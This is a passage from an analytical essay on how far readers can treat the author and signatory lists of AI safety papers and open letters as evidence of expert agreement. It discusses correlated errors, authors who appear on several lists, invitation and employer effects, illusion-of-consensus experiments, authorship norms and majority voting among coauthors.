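Adding more people of the same kind soon stops helping, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion (22 authors) would count as 3.0 independent opinions, the 2020 report (59 authors) as 3.2, and *Pacing the Frontier* (1,386 signatories) as 3.3. A 42nd author like the other 41 would add about 0.004 of an opinion, while someone whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add a whole one, provided readers weighed that person's view separately. Organisers who want a convincing list would therefore gain more from inviting one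 well-informed outsider than from inviting ten more colleagues.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation, but both vary on real lists. Colleagues who have already written together, like most of the Google DeepMind authors on the 2025 paper about monitoring AI reasoning, probably make more similar errors than authors from different organisations. For a simple average, the mean correlation across all pairs can replace ρ. The formula is still only a rough guide here, because it concerns numerical estimates and adding one's name to a paper is a yes-or-no decision.

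Readers can also easily mistake agreement for correlated error. Forty-one people might agree because the evidence is good, in which case their agreement doesn't suggest that they would all be wrong together. Estimating ρ properly would require their past answers to many questions that have since been settled. Nobody has such a record for questions like whether people will lose control of AI.

### The same people on several lists

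Readers who follow the subject may also count the same person more than once. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) list 125 author names in total, belonging to 116 different people. Eight people appear more than once, and only Yoshua Bengio appears on all three. The table also includes the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion.

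| Lists | Authors in common |
|---|---|
| 2020 report and "Managing extreme AI risks" | Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj |
| 2020 report and 2025 paper | Bengio, Elizabeth Barnes, Allan Dafoe, Jasmine Wang |
| "Managing extreme AI risks" and 2025 paper | Bengio, Anca Dragan |
| "Managing extreme AI risks" and 2026 paper | Seven people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Sören Mindermann and Dawn Song |

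The first three lists overlap less than a critic would expect if they suspected one small group of writing everything. The seven shared authors are a bigger concern, because they make up almost a third of the 2026 list.

Overlap is also greater among well-known people, whom journalists are most likely to mention. Of the first 20 signatories listed on the *Pacing the Frontier* site, five co-authored the 2025 paper: Mark Chen, Dragan, Shane Legg, Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever had endorsed it. Song had worked on "Managing extreme AI risks" and Jack Clark on the 2020 report. So nine of the 20 had already put their names to at least one of those three papers. The site lists senior people first, so the share is probably much lower among the other 1,366.

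A researcher can reasonably support several papers. Bengio can believe both that outsiders should audit AI companies and that companies should keep their models' reasoning readable. But the lists add up to 125 names, not 125 experts, because some people appear more than once. Nor does a later list independently confirm an earlier one when many of the same people are on both.

### How many people received an invitation

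In a field of 1,000 experts, an organiser who wants 41 supporters for a proposal has 900 people to choose from if 90% of the field agrees, and still has 100 if only 10% agrees. An organiser who knows which experts are likely to agree can fill the list either way, and the two lists will look the same. From the names alone, a reader can conclude only that at least 41 of the 1,000 experts, or about 4%, agree.

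Knowing how many people were invited would make it much easier to judge agreement from a list of names. An organiser who picked people at random would need to ask about 46 to find 41 supporters if 90% agreed, but about 410 if only 10% did. Even with 90% support, some refusals would be very likely, because the chance that 41 randomly chosen people would all agree is about 1 in 75.

Refusals are still hard to interpret, because people also decline when they are busy or their employer objects. But readers would learn more from even a rough count, like the one Field and colleagues gave for their interviews, than from the names.

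Physicists can sometimes judge agreement better from a list of names, because a large experiment has a known membership. In 2008 the team running a particle detector at Fermilab, an American laboratory, posted a paper on unexplained extra muons, a type of particle. Some members thought these might be a sign of new physics. Nearly a third of the roughly 600 scientists on the team refused to sign. The more than 400 names that remained would look like overwhelming agreement on an AI paper, but anyone who knew the size of the team could see that its members were deeply divided.

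AI safety has no membership list, so both sides of a dispute can collect an impressive number of names. In a field split 900 to 100, the minority could collect 80 names while the majority, which sees less need for a public statement, collects 41. Someone comparing the lengths of the two lists would then wrongly conclude that the minority view is more common.

### Names that employers keep off a list

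A missing name is also poor evidence of disagreement. Suppose that half of 200 company employees agree with a statement, that 30% of those who agree get permission to sign and do so, and that nobody who disagrees signs. Thirty names appear on the list, and 70 of the 170 people left off it agree. Learning that an employee's name is missing therefore lowers the chance that they agree only from 50% to about 41%.

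If the company let 90% of supporters sign, only ten of the 110 people missing from the list would agree, or about 9%. A missing name would then be much stronger evidence that someone doesn't agree. Readers therefore need to know an employer's rules on signing before they can interpret the absence of its employees' names.

For a research paper, the 30% would also have to account for the chance that the organisers invited the person. At a lab with hundreds of researchers, most are not invited. If 100 of a lab's 200 researchers agreed with the paper, but only one of those 100 was invited and got permission, 99 of the 199 missing people would agree with it. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing about a person's views from their absence.

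Several missing names from one company may be no more informative than one missing name. The 2026 paper lists nobody under Google DeepMind. Suppose ten colleagues there supported a paper and each had a separate 30% chance of being allowed to join it. All ten would be missing only about 3% of the time. If one manager decided for the whole group, with the same 30% chance of approval, all ten would be missing 70% of the time.

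The calculation also assumes that everyone who signs agrees. That is too generous, because many early signatories of the 2023 pause letter had serious doubts about it. If ten of the 100 employees who disagreed signed anyway, perhaps to please a manager or draw attention to the subject, the list would have 40 names, and only three quarters of them would be supporters.

### Whether readers notice a shared source

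These problems would matter less if readers took them into account. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people can distinguish many independent sources from many reports of one source. They ran five online experiments in the United States, each with 240 people in three equal groups.

In the first experiment, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. The second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The third group, the baseline, read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

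The table shows how many points higher than the baseline the other two groups' average ratings were.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| 3. As in the first, but participants identified the sources before giving a rating | 14 | 11 |
| 4. As in the first, among people who had just said that different sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
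| 5. News articles on whether a bear had appeared at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four experiments, the gap between the two columns was small enough to be due to chance. Participants in every group could identify the sources they had read about better than chance, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Readers might assume that journalists check their experts, so for the second experiment Yousif and colleagues used essays by students, who couldn't have verified claims about tax policy.

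The fourth experiment's result is the least certain. Only half of its participants had said that different sources were more believable, so those numbers came from small groups, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of six points. In the third experiment, people discounted the repeated source somewhat once Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings, and a replication gave the same result.

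People reasoned much better about the bear example, where they understood that four articles quoting one pupil still amount to one witness. They were worse at applying the same logic to economists, probably because economic forecasts depend on expert judgement that readers can't easily check. Most claims in AI safety papers are closer to expert forecasts than to eyewitness reports.

Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) describe one explanation for this result in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*. Participants may have doubted that the four economists were independent, since economists often use the same data. In a 2022 study, people gave more weight to different sources once the researchers had stressed that the sources were independent. Similar doubts would be sensible about coauthors on an AI safety paper, who have often read the same studies.

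Alister and colleagues also looked at individuals, because an average can hide opposite reactions. They analysed 75 people's judgements of 60 claims, each made after reading four social media posts about the claim. About a third of the people reacted to whether the posts shared a source. Three quarters of these found different sources more convincing, and the rest found a shared source more convincing. The journal article *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, with 78 participants and 60 claims, also reports that most people did not respond to whether sources were independent. It looks like a fuller account of the same experiment, so the two publications should probably count as one finding.

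Repeating one expert's view raises people's confidence only up to a point. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed 132 participants up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. After four favourable posts, citing several experts rather than one made little difference to participants' confidence. With more posts, confidence kept rising among those who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with 146 participants and posts that mostly opposed the crops. Earlier studies, which typically used three or four reports, may therefore have exaggerated how easily repetition fools people.

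None of these experiments used author lists. They apply more directly to news coverage, such as when Silicon Republic repeated VentureBeat's description of the 2020 report's authors, so readers of both articles had only one source for that description.

It can also be reasonable to trust a source more because several people rely on it. Alister and colleagues point out that each person may have examined the source and decided it was worth using. Similarly, 41 authors would give readers a good reason to trust a paper if each had checked it carefully, even though they produced a single text.

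### Whether authors must believe what they publish

If authors had to believe everything they published, each name would at least guarantee that person's agreement. Philosophers disagree about whether there should be such a rule. Buckwalter (2023) gives the most direct defence of one in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, arguing that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. Buckwalter accepts that the rule has drawbacks but concludes that research as a whole benefits from it.

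One reason to want this rule is that most readers can't repeat a study, so they rely partly on knowing that somebody familiar with its weaknesses still finds it convincing. If authors may publish conclusions they privately doubt, readers lose that reassurance and may never learn about the doubts. The rule would also discourage people from putting their names on a joint paper to be associated with respected coauthors.

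Coauthors don't always agree with everything in their paper. The biologist Richard Lewontin published a famous critique of evolutionary theory with Stephen Jay Gould in 1979, usually known as the "Spandrels" paper. Lewontin later said in an interview that Gould had written most of it and that he himself hadn't completely agreed with the more combative sections. The paper had only two authors, so a reader could hardly have guessed that one of them had reservations.

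Plakias argued in 2019 that no rule requires authors to believe what they publish. Dang and Bright went further in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (2021), arguing that a scientist may properly publish a false conclusion that they don't believe and that the total evidence doesn't support.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays were pairs of particles, one positive and one negative. He knew that most physicists preferred a wave theory and that some experiments were hard to explain with his particle theory. In a private letter in 1910 he called the pairs only the "best model to be devised at present". Bragg was wrong, but his articles provoked useful research, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for work on X-rays and crystals.

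Dang and Bright use cases like this to argue that researchers should not have to believe the conclusions they publish. Science advances when different groups pursue rival ideas and publish what they find, and at most one of several conflicting conclusions can be true. New findings on hard problems often turn out to be wrong, so a researcher who knows this history has good reason to doubt her own result, however well she did the work. If belief were required, she could publish only if she were ignorant of the history or arrogant enough to think she was an exception. Dang and Bright suggest asking instead whether the conclusion would be justified if the only evidence were the study itself and the earlier research that her field expects her to take into account.

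This is a good defence of publishing a daring hypothesis, and it could apply to some technical claims in joint AI papers. For example, Korbak and colleagues argue that current models must write out their reasoning to solve sufficiently hard problems. Other researchers can test that claim, so it matters little whether all 41 authors are sure of it.

But Dang and Bright's argument explicitly excludes statements addressed to policymakers or the public, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They write that a different standard applies to such statements but don't specify it. "Managing extreme AI risks" and the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion both advise governments, so their authors can't use this argument to excuse signing recommendations they doubt. A government may have to vote on a law next month, so it can't treat a recommendation as one of many hypotheses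 to test over the next decade.

A compromise would be to let authors defend claims they doubt if they also tell readers what they doubt and why. A general no-endorsement note includes neither. The reasons matter because an author's doubts often come from evidence that readers would want to consider.

### Deciding what a divided group should publish

Coauthors who disagree still have to settle on one text. One proposal in the philosophy of science is that a majority of the authors should support each claim in a joint paper after discussing it. They wouldn't necessarily need a formal vote, but the text should match what a vote would have produced.

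But voting can create a strange problem. Suppose three authors agree that governments should require licences if and only if AI could soon escape human control and licences would reduce that danger.

| | AI could soon escape control | Licences would reduce the danger | Governments should require licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
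| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for licences and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent results for every possible combination of opinions if it also gives all authors equal weight, treats all claims alike and always produces a verdict on each claim.

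The majority proposal doesn't guarantee that the group can publish. If the majority's positions contradict each other, the group should keep discussing them or not publish. Requiring unanimity would also avoid contradictions, but a group of hundreds could then publish very little, since one person could block any sentence.

A majority rule would be much more useful to readers than most existing notes. Readers would know that at least 30 of the 2020 report's 59 authors supported each recommendation, whereas the report's note identifies only five supporters. On a paper with 41 authors, the minimum would be 21.

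One objection to equal votes is that some coauthors know more than others. The physicist Carlo Rubbia once told his team that people working on one part of an experiment should have more say about it than people who weren't. Supporters of equal votes reply that experts should use their knowledge to persuade their colleagues during the discussion, and that if they fail, their status shouldn't decide the matter.

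That works better for a small team with similar training than for the 2020 report, where most authors would have had to trust the specialists on some sections. A vote of 59 to 0 on secure chips might then reflect two or three informed opinions and the other authors' trust in them. It might be better to publish two numbers for each recommendation, one for all the authors and one for those who worked on that section.

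Supporters of the majority rule designed it for scientific findings, but many AI papers also make policy recommendations, which these supporters accept may need different rules. If the authors split 21 to 20 on a policy question, the public should know the count, and preferably the minority's reasons, because "the authors recommend" would hide how close the vote was.

### When it makes sense to rely on names

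A non-expert can still reasonably consider who supports a paper. A minister can't personally check whether a new model design will make AI reasoning unreadable, and neither can most voters, so they have to rely on someone. People who have studied the question for years are a better choice than a confident newspaper columnist. Ignoring all expert support because it is imperfect would leave them with less evidence.

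A few independent opinions can be strong evidence. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a reader starts out undecided. One expert's answer should raise the reader's confidence in that answer to 70%, and the same answer from three such experts, each judging independently, should raise it to about 93%. So a list of 41 names that is worth only three independent opinions could still be strong evidence, if those three had been equally free to disagree.

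The calculation works only if the experts might have given the other answer. If an organiser approached only people already known to agree, their agreement can't raise the reader's confidence in this way. Choosing supporters in advance can weaken a list more than correlated errors do, leaving it almost worthless as evidence of what experts in general think.

A researcher who understands how models learn may know little about whether a licensing law would work, and the 70% figure is meaningless for a question that nobody has a record of answering correctly. A non-expert has better reason to defer to the 2025 paper's authors on why models write out their reasoning than on what companies should be obliged to do about it.

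A list can still disprove the claim that no serious expert holds a view, however its organisers chose the names. "Managing extreme AI risks" carried the names of three Turing Award winners, and its warning should have changed the mind of any politician who had thought that only science fiction fans worried about losing control of AI. The politician would have needed a survey to learn how common the worry was among AI researchers.
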